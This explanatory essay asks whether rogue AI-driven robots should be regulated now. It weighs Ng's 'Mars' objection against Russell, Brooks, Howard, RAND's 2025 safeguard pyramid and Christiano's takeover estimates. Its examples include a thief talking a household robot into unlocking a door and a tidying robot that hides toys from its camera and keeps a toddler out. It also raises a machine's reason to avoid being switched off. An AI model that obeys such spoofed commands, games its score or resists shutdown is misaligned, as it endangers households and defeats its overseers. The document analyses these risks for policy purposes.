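# Are rogue AI-driven robots science fiction or a reason to regulate now?

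## What a rogue robot would be, and how far robots have come

A rogue robot is a robot that acts harmfully against the wishes of the people responsible for it. For most of the history of robotics, the idea was confined to plays and films, because real robots stood in factories and repeated movements that a programmer had fixed in advance. But engineers now run some robots with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. These models also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine is called embodied AI. The machine may be a cart, a mechanical arm, a four-legged "robot dog" or a humanoid, which is a robot shaped roughly like a person and meant for many tasks.

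People disagree about whether governments should write rules for rogue robots now. Those who raise the prematurity objection think such rules should wait because the danger is fictional, distant or too unclear to act on. Lawmakers who regulate a machine before it exists may well guess wrong about it, and makers of useful robots then suffer for the mistake. Others worry about governance lag, the time between a technology's spread and the arrival of rules that fit it. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) wants a safety framework operating before AI-driven robots reach hospital wards and city streets, and considers current law in Britain, the US and the EU unprepared for them. Elections and lobbying could lengthen the lag if they lead to years of weak or unenforced AI rules just as robots spread. The dispute is not simply between industry and its critics, since The Robot Report, a trade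 publication, has noted that unclear liability is prompting calls for clear frameworks.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) traces the word "robot" to *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took the word from a Czech term for forced labour. The play, in which the robots rebel and the humans fare badly, is also a source of the fear of rogue robots.

### Malfunction, hijacking and misalignment

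Rebellion is only one route to harm, and people on opposite sides of the dispute are often picturing different ones.

A malfunction is harm caused by error or bad judgement, without a hostile person or a contrary goal. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The kettle's tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. If a hand gets in the way and the robot keeps pouring, that is a malfunction, even though every motor followed the software's commands exactly.

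In a hijacking, a person takes over or misdirects someone else's robot. For example, a thief could call through the letterbox, claim to be the locksmith and ask the household robot to open the door, all without hacking a computer. Barez argues that robots that plan in human language can be tricked this way, and tests by Barez and colleagues on several robots, including a commercial robot dog, support this.

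Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. For example, a company might train a tidying robot on a score that rises whenever its camera sees a clear floor. The robot may learn to push toys behind the sofa, where the camera can't see them. If a toddler keeps pulling them out again, it may learn to keep the toddler out of the room. This can happen without any fault in the robot or interference from anyone. A more skilled robot usually malfunctions less often, but it is more dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

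These cases can look identical to a bystander. A robot that blocks a doorway might have a faulty sensor, be following a stranger's instruction, or be pursuing some goal that blocking the doorway helps it achieve. An investigator could tell them apart only from a record of what the robot sensed, what people told it and what the software then commanded.

Malfunction, hijacking and misalignment differ a good deal in how soon they could happen. Any robot can malfunction today. Hijacking becomes possible once a robot takes instructions by voice or over a network, and some robots on sale already do. The timing of misalignment is the hardest to predict. To do serious harm, a misaligned robot would need a model that can pursue a goal over many steps and a body that can do damage along the way, and robot bodies are still poor.

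Each problem also needs different rules. Familiar machine-safety measures can prevent much of the harm from malfunction. These include testing before sale, limits on speed and force, a stop button, and a duty to report accidents. A robot could meet all of those requirements and still open the door to the thief, because ordinary accident tests don't simulate an attack. Hijacking calls for security rules about who may give a robot orders and how quickly the maker must fix a vulnerability. For misalignment, regulators would have to examine the model itself before it goes into a robot, and require an off switch that works without the model's cooperation. A person can therefore consistently think that rules for misaligned robots are premature and rules for malfunctioning ones are overdue.

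Barez proposes separating safety from the AI model's decisions, with a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These safeguards would help whatever the cause of the bad command, provided that a hijacker could not switch them off as well.

### How a foundation model drives a robot

The traditional industrial robot is an arm. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, follows an international standard in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A programmer writes out the arm's movements, a technician locks the arm in a metal cage, and the arm repeats the movements. As Barez explains, industrial safety standards developed around this arrangement. If engineers can map the arm's path, they can limit the risk with a cage or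 a laser tripwire. The arm does not need to understand people because the cage keeps them away.

Suppose a robot's owner asks it to "clean up a spill" in the kitchen. No programmer has specified this kitchen, spill or cloth in advance. Developers commonly split the job between two models, like the pair Google DeepMind (2025) described. A planning model uses the request and camera images to infer what the owner probably wants and write a plan: find a cloth, pick it up, wipe the floor, put the cloth in the sink. A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and the current instruction into motor commands. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a later version of the planner that also processes continuous video, tracks its own progress and adapts if something goes wrong. The planner can look things up with Google Search during the task.

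The robot makes its plan only after it receives a request, so safety engineers have no path known in advance to put a cage around. They can test the robot on a thousand spills, but the next kitchen will contain something that was in none of the tests.

By the autumn of 2026 the planner no longer had to be a special robotics model. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) showed a general-purpose Google model controlling Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot dog with an arm on its back. The task was to pick up two soda cans and drop them into a bin with a foot pedal. The model built a simulated copy of the bin, practised balancing on three legs in the simulation, and then had the real robot step on the pedal and let go of the can. In another demonstration, without specific training for the task, it used a simple robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside.

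Google chose which demonstrations to show, and its instructions were much more detailed than a casual spoken request. Its engineers told the model where the cans were and which checks to make before lowering the foot. For the mug, they supplied a coordinate grid and a menu of ready-made motions such as "grasp" and "place". Still, the model chose the motions and their order itself, and any developer can try a general-purpose model on a robot.

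AI models now control more of a robot's body, too. Google DeepMind's earlier robot models mostly moved an upper body at a table, but the July 2026 version can make a humanoid walk, crouch and balance while it handles objects, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). It can also adapt to a new robot body within a few hours. That is convenient for manufacturers, but a flaw in one model could appear in many makes of robot at once. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor in November and advertised better dexterity, reliability and safety.

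### Where robots stand in late 2026

Nearly all working industrial robots are still the older kind, and most do one job, such as spraying paint on cars. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 5 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, the largest group of which moves goods.

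Humanoids are few by comparison, but their number is growing fast. Rachman and colleagues put 2024 shipments at about 2,500 and give a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. That projection now looks too high. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported on December 4 that makers shipped just over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and just over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. To reach 82,000, they would have to ship some 44,000 in the last quarter, nearly three times the third-quarter total. Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts a little over 50,000 for the year, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) relayed a forecast of 60,000.

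Nobody has a firm count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026 alone: 19,100 worldwide, 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Even 50,000 would be twenty times the figure for 2024 and about 1% of the number of industrial robots already at work.

What humanoids do matters more for safety than how many there are, and much of what they do is not yet ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. According to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, production rose tenfold in 2025, to over 20,000, while real-world use rose by just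 10%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments in early 2026, but that figure probably includes robots rented to perform at events, a busy trade in China.

This supports the view that there is time. The newest figures support it less, because most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, as Eastmoney reported. Park visitors have had no safety training, and no fence separates them from the robots.

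Publicity about robots has run well ahead of their abilities. In Beijing in 2026, a humanoid finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. A year earlier, the robots' time had been over two and a half hours. Barez notes that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it in case something broke. The result is a real advance in legs and balance. As a test of judgement, though, the race was closer to the work of a caged arm than to work in a kitchen, because the organisers had removed surprises from the course.

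Hands are a weaker point. Rachman and colleagues judge that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones, and that a strong wind might knock over a state-of-the-art humanoid. Constantin noted that Google DeepMind's own figures for its July model showed robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Poor hands limit what a hijacked or misaligned robot could do, but they also make malfunctions such as spills and dropped cups more likely.

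Then there is reliability, where a simple sum from Rachman and colleagues is worth working through. Take a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. One movement in a hundred goes wrong:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 errors a day.

To bring that down to one error a day, the robot would need to succeed 99.99% of the time. Errors also accumulate within a task. If a chore takes 50 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%.

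Most robot errors, such as dropping a sock, hurt nobody. But suppose, purely for illustration, that one error in 10,000 injures someone. A robot that makes 100 errors a day would then cause an injury about every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would cause ten a day. More robots would mean more injuries even if the technology did not improve, which is why the shipment figures bear on the case for rules.

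Demonstrations also reveal little about rare failures. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to begin working outside safety cages within 18 months, but points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems that let a fleet learn from its failures. Cass's employer has an interest in that diagnosis, but the comparison is fair because cars drive on mapped roads under traffic laws, while robots in a home with children and pets would have no such maps or rules.

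Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently put the time until robots are part of daily life at "between 5 to 10 years", Rachman and colleagues report. Three years ago Tan would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago perhaps ten years. Tan works for a company that builds these systems, and one engineer's estimate is weak evidence for any particular date. The size of the revision is harder to dismiss, because Tan had been a sceptic. If the near end of the range is right, robots will be an everyday sight around 2031, and a large technology law can easily take that long to go from first draft to full effect.

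## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, and the replies

The best-known dismissal of rogue robots came from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and co-founded the online course company Coursera. In a 2015 interview recorded in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, by then at the Chinese search company Baidu, responded to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng compared stopping AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars and overcrowd it hundreds of years from now, Ng said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

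Ng used the line again at an industry conference in San Francisco in March 2016, saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng had no objection to others forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. Ng saw job losses as the more immediate worry and suggested that governments might pay people a basic income, or pay them to study.

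Ng told Splinter the argument behind the joke, which was that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. As evidence, he said that translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all of AI's value at the time came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Labelled examples are scarce, and Ng hoped for a breakthrough in learning without them, but thought nobody could predict when it would come. The foundation models that now run some robots learn largely from material that nobody labelled by hand, so that obstacle has mostly gone.

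Ng's Mars comparison was about "evil" AI and "killer" robots, an extreme form of misalignment, so quoting it against every rule for robots takes it further than Ng did. Ng was much more willing to prepare for malfunctions. In the same 2016 talk, Ng described a self-driving car approaching a construction worker who holds up a hand to stop it. The car might not understand the gesture, so Ng suggested giving the worker a wireless beacon that the car could detect, and thought society would have to adapt its roads in this way.

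### Five claims in one objection

The objection that it is too early to act usually combines five claims: the danger is far off, nothing useful can be done about it yet, worrying about it distracts from present harms, the fear comes from films, and early rules would prevent real benefits. A person can believe any one of these without believing the others.

Ng has put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. The standard reply comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he argues that when to start working on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in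 advance how long a defence would take to build.

Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is false, because companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. The comparison sounds convincing because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He compares AI development instead to a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

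This shows that a danger being far off is not enough reason to delay regulation, but it doesn't establish when to start. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a misaligned robot. If Ng was right that the danger is hundreds of years away, Russell's own rule would allow a long wait before starting on any law that takes a decade to write.

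The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the best case that nothing useful can be done yet. In a short post from December 2017, *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, he points out that a law is useless unless it changes somebody's behaviour. "Show me one explicit change of behavior that you would like to see," he asked those who wanted controls on AI. He wanted to know who would have to do what differently and how that would make the world safer, but he had heard only that "we must control it".

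Brooks's complaint was fair at the time, but a single workable rule is enough to answer it. One such rule would require manufacturers to fit the separate emergency brake that Barez proposes. Another would require them to repair reported security holes within a fixed number of days, to help prevent hijacking. RAND, a US research organisation, also made a detailed case for robot rules in 2025. The complaint has therefore been answered for malfunction and hijacking, but it still has some force for misalignment. Russell's main remedy, to stop building AI that pursues a fixed objective, is a research programme, and an inspector could not yet check a robot against it.

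Brooks also advised people who object to what a weapon does to seek a ban on that action, whatever technology the weapon uses. Engineers reached the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without anything that today's practitioners would call AI, and they could build swarms of killer drones without it too. The same approach suits household robots. A limit on how hard a robot may push against a child would cover both a conventionally programmed arm and a humanoid run by a foundation model, and it would still apply when the software changed.

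The philosopher Don Howard argues that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, was replying to a 2017 speech in which Musk urged US state governors to begin regulating AI because it threatened human existence. Part of Howard's case is about arithmetic. If people treat extinction as an infinite loss, then any probability above zero, however small, multiplied by that loss is still infinite:

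p × ∞ = ∞ for every p > 0.

The risk then outweighs every possible benefit. But every innovation carries a tiny chance of unimagined disaster, so the same reasoning would forbid all innovation. Howard also complains that fear of an apocalypse takes attention that people should give to autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. Ng agreed, and wrote that leaders were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom".

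Howard is right about the infinite loss, but the case for robot rules does not depend on it, because robots can also cause finite harms with ordinary probabilities, such as scalded hands and burgled houses. The point about attention is stronger, since legislatures have limited time and regulators have a limited number of engineers. But the present and future problems with robots overlap a good deal. A brake that stops a misaligned robot also stops a malfunctioning one, and autonomous weapons, which Howard lists among the urgent present problems, are robots.

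Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that the EU's AI Act already covers both kinds of danger in one recital, a numbered paragraph explaining the law's purpose. The recital includes major accidents and cyberattacks alongside loss of control over AI. Enforcing rules on both is much harder than mentioning both in a paragraph, so Howard's worry about limited attention still partly applies.

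In 2022, an AI researcher argued that almost every film about killer robots gets them wrong, but that the United Nations should regulate killer robots immediately. Writing in The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public, the researcher said that sentient humanoids with evil intent were "many decades, if not centuries, away". The concern was much simpler machines, such as armed drones only a little more sophisticated than those in a hobby shop, with algorithms taking over more of the work of finding and destroying targets. Six robotics companies, including the maker of Spot, had just pledged not to weaponise their robots. The researcher thought the pledge was mostly for show because other people had already mounted guns on copies of Spot.

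Most of these weapons are not rogue robots in the sense used here, because they kill the people their operators intend to kill. A drone becomes a rogue robot if it malfunctions and hits a school bus, or if an enemy takes it over.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI whom Russell quotes, makes a more careful version of the claim about films. He says that AI systems will not have destructive emotions such as jealousy, or an instinct for self-preservation, unless people build them in. Russell answers that no emotion is necessary. A machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Brooks raised a different objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell accepts that it might, but understanding a problem gives the machine no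 reason to avoid it if the objective leaves it out. The tidying robot that keeps a toddler out of the room could predict the crying exactly, but the crying would not affect its score.

Russell's argument is stronger than Ng's, at least on the point that an AI can be misaligned without being malicious. Experiments are needed to find out how often real AI models behave like this, and whether they do so when controlling a robot.

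Early rules also have drawbacks. Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as saying that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Robots could bring similar benefits. Rachman and colleagues imagine a crowded public care home in 2036 where humanoids carry the laundry, coffee and applesauce, giving the exhausted staff time to talk to the residents. If a badly written law delayed those robots by three years, many residents would not live to see them. Ng is also concerned about competition. Constantin reports that in 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Unlike large companies, start-ups often can't afford a compliance department.

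Russell replies that failing to manage a risk can do more harm than managing it, as nuclear power showed. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the industry's growth slowed, and from 1991 to 2010 the world added net nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. Nuclear plants were also expensive, so that figure overstates how much growth better safety alone would have preserved. John Thornhill made the same argument about AI in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), writing that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a public backlash and an overreaction by regulators.

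Some rules also cost companies much more than others. Having to report injuries would mean some paperwork for a robot maker, while needing a licence for every software update might put a small company out of business. The claim about lost benefits is a good reason to start with cheap rules rather than have none.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The Collingridge dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, underlies the whole argument. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

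Howard gives a good example of how little people can foresee. A report on technology trends that President Roosevelt commissioned in 1937 missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, even though the science behind nearly all of them already existed. If a parliament had ignored Ng in 2016 and passed a detailed robot law, its drafters would have looked at the robots of the day and might well have required every manufacturer to submit a map of its robot arm's movements before sale. A robot that plans its own movements after hearing a request has no such map, so the law would have banned it by accident or failed to cover it at all.

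Waiting can make regulation harder. Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want limits on AI weapons before these become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). New rules for civilian robots may not reach the machines already in use. A manufacturer can send a software update to a robot in somebody's kitchen to tighten the rules on who may give it orders, but an update can't add a physical brake.

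So the dilemma supports neither side in general, but it helps in deciding when to adopt particular rules. Where a mistake would be easy to reverse, as with accident reporting, lawmakers lose little by acting early, and the reports give them some of the knowledge they lack. Hardware requirements are harder to time because they are the easiest to get wrong in advance and the most expensive to add later.

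### Working out a start date

Russell's point about preparation can be put as a subtraction. Take the number of years until the danger arrives and subtract the number of years that rules need:

time left to wait = years to the danger − years needed for rules.

It is time to start when the answer reaches zero, and a negative answer means the right moment has passed. Under Ng's original view, the formula supports waiting. If the danger is 200 years away and rules take seven years to make, lawmakers can wait 193 years. Ng and Russell could both accept the formula and disagree only about the numbers.

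The EU supplies a number for the rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the safeguards for machinery that are to replace the Act's own are due by August 2028, which makes about seven years. For the danger, take Tan's estimate that robots will be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years:

5 − 7 = −2

10 − 7 = 3

Work on the rules should therefore have begun two years ago, or should begin within three years.

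Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robots are equally likely to arrive at any moment between five and ten years from now. It would be a mistake to take the midpoint of that range and relax, because a law begun today would take seven years. It would come too late if the robots arrived in the first two years of the range, and the chance of that is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The chance rises to 60% if lawmakers wait a year before starting, 80% if they wait two years, and 100% if they wait three.

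Tan's estimate is the weakest number in the calculation, because Tan was estimating when robots will be part of daily life, not when they will be dangerous. The answer also depends on the kind of rogue robot. Robots can already malfunction, so that danger is zero years away and the rules are seven years late. The danger of hijacking is almost as near. For misalignment, nobody has a reliable estimate of when the danger will arrive, and preparing for it includes research that has no timetable, so the subtraction gives no usable answer.

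The seven-year figure also comes from one very broad law in one place. Regulators can sometimes move faster, for instance by recalling a dangerous product under an existing law. International agreements can take far longer. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years and will run for at least two more. Assuming 15 years instead of seven puts the start date between five and ten years ago.

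Then there is the installed base. If a law covers only new robots and a robot lasts five years, then unprotected machines could stay in use for five years after the law takes effect. The full preparation time would be twelve years, and even the far end of Tan's range would give a negative answer:

10 − 12 = −2.

The sum can mislead in the other direction too. It is based on the danger arriving on a particular day, like Russell's asteroid, but injuries from robots will probably rise gradually with the number of robots. A late law would still prevent most of the later injuries. General laws on product safety also apply to robots already, so a negative answer does not mean that nobody has prepared anything. Finally, the sum is only reliable if the drafters know what to write. If a parliament starts on time but writes its law for the wrong kind of machine, it may have to start again.

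The calculation is still an answer to Ng's Mars comparison as applied to robots. Waiting was reasonable with the numbers Ng used in 2015. With a range of 5 to 10 years, waiting is justified only if a law can be made very quickly or the robots arrive very late.

### How the objection has aged

Ng has not changed his position. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported that a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives. It also described how new warnings from inside the industry revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control. Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to influence regulation. Constantin, who reported the interview, found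 that the wave of alarming posts looked more like imitation than a coordinated campaign. Ng's remarks restate the claims about distance, films and the burden of rules. Because they concern extinction, they don't show what he would say about a rule for emergency brakes.

Brooks remains sceptical about robots, as the title of a recent essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, shows. His doubts support the claim that the danger is distant, at least for robots that would need skilled hands to do harm. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* repeated his warning that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of ability and intelligence. A humanoid looks as if it could do whatever a person does. This is a reason for caution now, since people who overestimate a robot may trust it to handle a kettle or look after a child. Doubts about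 dexterity have no bearing on Brooks's earlier challenge to name a useful rule.

Other experts now expect very capable AI soon. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, spoke in July 2026 of a "precious window before AGI arrives" and called for urgent action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In October The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Hassabis was already concerned about AI more than a decade ago, when he made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. But his forecast is directly relevant to Ng's claim that the danger is distant. If he is right, and rules for AGI took as long as the EU's rules for machinery, they would arrive four or five years after AGI.

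Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, went further in November. He opened his talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and run the world as humans do today, and nobody who wants to stop them can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the next year alone. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. The two estimates are compatible because an AI that could overthrow a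 government might not try.

Ng, by contrast, told the Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which might not cause extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if only one takeover in a thousand ended in extinction, his figure for a single year would imply odds of one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than Ng's for a hundred years. Neither estimate comes from a record of past cases, and when well-informed people differ this much, lawmakers have no single expert view to use in their calculations.

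Christiano also gives a specific answer to Brooks's question about who should do what differently. He says the AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. This has little to do with robots, however. Christiano believes that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control, so the clumsiness of robot hands would be no safeguard, and a good law on household robots would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of takeover. His forecast weakens the claim that misaligned AI in general is far off, but it adds little to the case for regulating robots in particular.

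The UN's decision on autonomous weapons is closer to the subject. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, a conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will countries decide whether to make it legally binding. The treaty they met under has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. By one campaign group's count, 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The US preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover such weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, it also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final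 report, and the countries settled on "elaborate" instead.

The decision counts against the claim that nothing useful can be done yet, because even governments that dislike binding rules agreed that there was something to draft. The UN's working definition would probably satisfy Brooks, because it doesn't mention AI and defines the weapons by what they do, which is to identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The talks are also relevant to the claims about films and distraction. They concern the simple armed machines that The Conversation's author worried about in 2022, and Howard had named autonomous weapons as one of the real problems that apocalyptic talk was drawing attention away from.

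They also show how long preparation can take. Activists cited by ABC News say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, whose country and six others had asked for treaty negotiations to begin. The experts' text is due in 2028, and a single government will still be able to keep it from becoming law.

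## RAND's 2025 case for regulating robots before they spread

A national government can regulate civilian robots without waiting for a treaty. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and two colleagues at RAND (2025) urged the US to start building the institutions for this now, because "after the technology arrives, it is likely too late". They mainly fear that robots could be hijacked on an enormous scale.

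### From many robots to one hijacked fleet

RAND argues that robots are multiplying, AI is becoming more general, and developers are starting to use foundation models to run robots. It adds that many robots may share a vulnerability, so one hack or malicious update could make them all hostile at once. Millions of robots might then be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", as Vermeer and colleagues put it.

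RAND's figure of millions of robots includes self-driving cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoids. RAND is most worried about robots that move around freely, have skilful hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI. Humanoids come closest, but makers have shipped only tens of thousands, and the robots' hands are still poor.

AGI matters to the argument because a hacker who took over 10,000 robots in 10,000 buildings would still have to decide what each one should do. An AGI could make all those decisions at once, and a misaligned AGI might take over the robots for its own ends, without any human hacker. The RAND paper calls a hijacked robot an insider threat, like a dishonest employee, because its owner has already let it into the building.

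There were good reasons to expect the third step, joining AI to robots, to go slowly. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, while data on touch and movement is far scarcer. This shortage still limits robots' manual dexterity, but it has been less of an obstacle to planning, since a general-purpose Google model worked out how a robot dog should use a pedal bin.

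Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
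| Hostile states | Threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The table has no separate row for misaligned AGI, although the paper says elsewhere that such an AGI could coordinate large attacks as a state might. The paper also doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is, and the likelihoods must differ enormously. Someone could follow a person home with a hijacked drone without any help from AGI, whereas general warfare by robots would require all four steps of the argument to come true.

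### A pyramid of safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that breaks down should lose its abilities gradually, go somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room, and wait for someone to collect it. In hazardous work, a person should monitor the crucial moments. The middle layer is security, which means keeping hackers out of the software and stopping people from tampering with the robot's body or attaching dangerous equipment. The top layer is law, which includes liability for manufacturers and sellers, safety standards, limits on where people may use robots, and outright bans.

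Safe design deals mostly with malfunction, and security with hijacking. The most direct remedies for misalignment are in the top layer, where two of the nine sample policies would restrict AGI itself. The first would ban AGI from the controller, the software that directs the robot's movements, and use a narrower AI specialised for navigation and the robot's task instead. An AGI could help create this narrower AI in advance, but the second policy would bar it from building or installing a controller without direct human permission and supervision.

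These two rules would be very hard to write. People do not fully agree on what AGI is, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report that shares two authors with the robot paper. An inspector can't look for AGI if the law can't define it. General-purpose models already choose some robots' movements, and a manufacturer could say that its model falls short of AGI.

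Limits on speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force of a joint) are much easier to check, because an inspector could measure them with ordinary instruments. Vermeer and colleagues suggest slower gardening and housekeeping robots, and a weaker grip for robots that lift elderly people, to avoid pinching them. Such limits would help whatever caused the dangerous movement, provided that software could not override them. They would also make robots less useful, because a robot strong enough to lift an adult out of bed is strong enough to injure one.

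A further policy would allow software updates only when a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent attackers from installing malicious code over the air and stop a faulty update from taking effect while a robot was carrying hot soup. Robots that charge often would also get regular security fixes. But if an attacker had already broken into the manufacturer and altered the official update, the authorised stations would deliver it to every robot that plugged in. Regulators would therefore also need a rule about how manufacturers check and sign their updates.

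Three more policies concern radio signals. Robots would carry one receiver that responds to warnings to keep away from places such as oil refineries, and another that puts them into a safe shutdown. A beacon would announce each robot's position and condition to people and machines nearby. Vermeer and colleagues note that stopping is not always safe. A ground robot can halt in a crowded square, but a drone has to land, so they would have it first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then reach a safe place to await repair.

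A shutdown receiver is useful only if the robot still obeys it after a hijacking. If the signal passes through software the attacker controls, the attacker can make the robot ignore it, which is one reason to build safety layers independent of the AI model. A forged signal could also do harm, for instance by stopping every delivery robot in a city. The authors propose encrypting a robot's link to its authorised human controller, and a shutdown signal would need similar protection.

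### The hacked vacuum cleaner and the hacked humanoid

Vermeer and colleagues base much of their proposal on least functionality, a design principle borrowed from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, because a hijacker cannot use an ability the robot lacks. They give the example of a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, which can do much less harm when hacked than a humanoid that can go almost anywhere a person can and might pick up whatever it finds there.

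Under the proposal, a robot that never needs to pick anything up would have no arms, and a robot that works in one room would not be built to move fast. Designers would also leave out unnecessary sensors and computing power. A manufacturer that wanted to add an ability would have to justify it, and regulators would need tests to judge the justification. The rules would also depend on the setting. The proposal would allow robot vacuum cleaners in most homes and offices with few rules, but ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the saving in labour.

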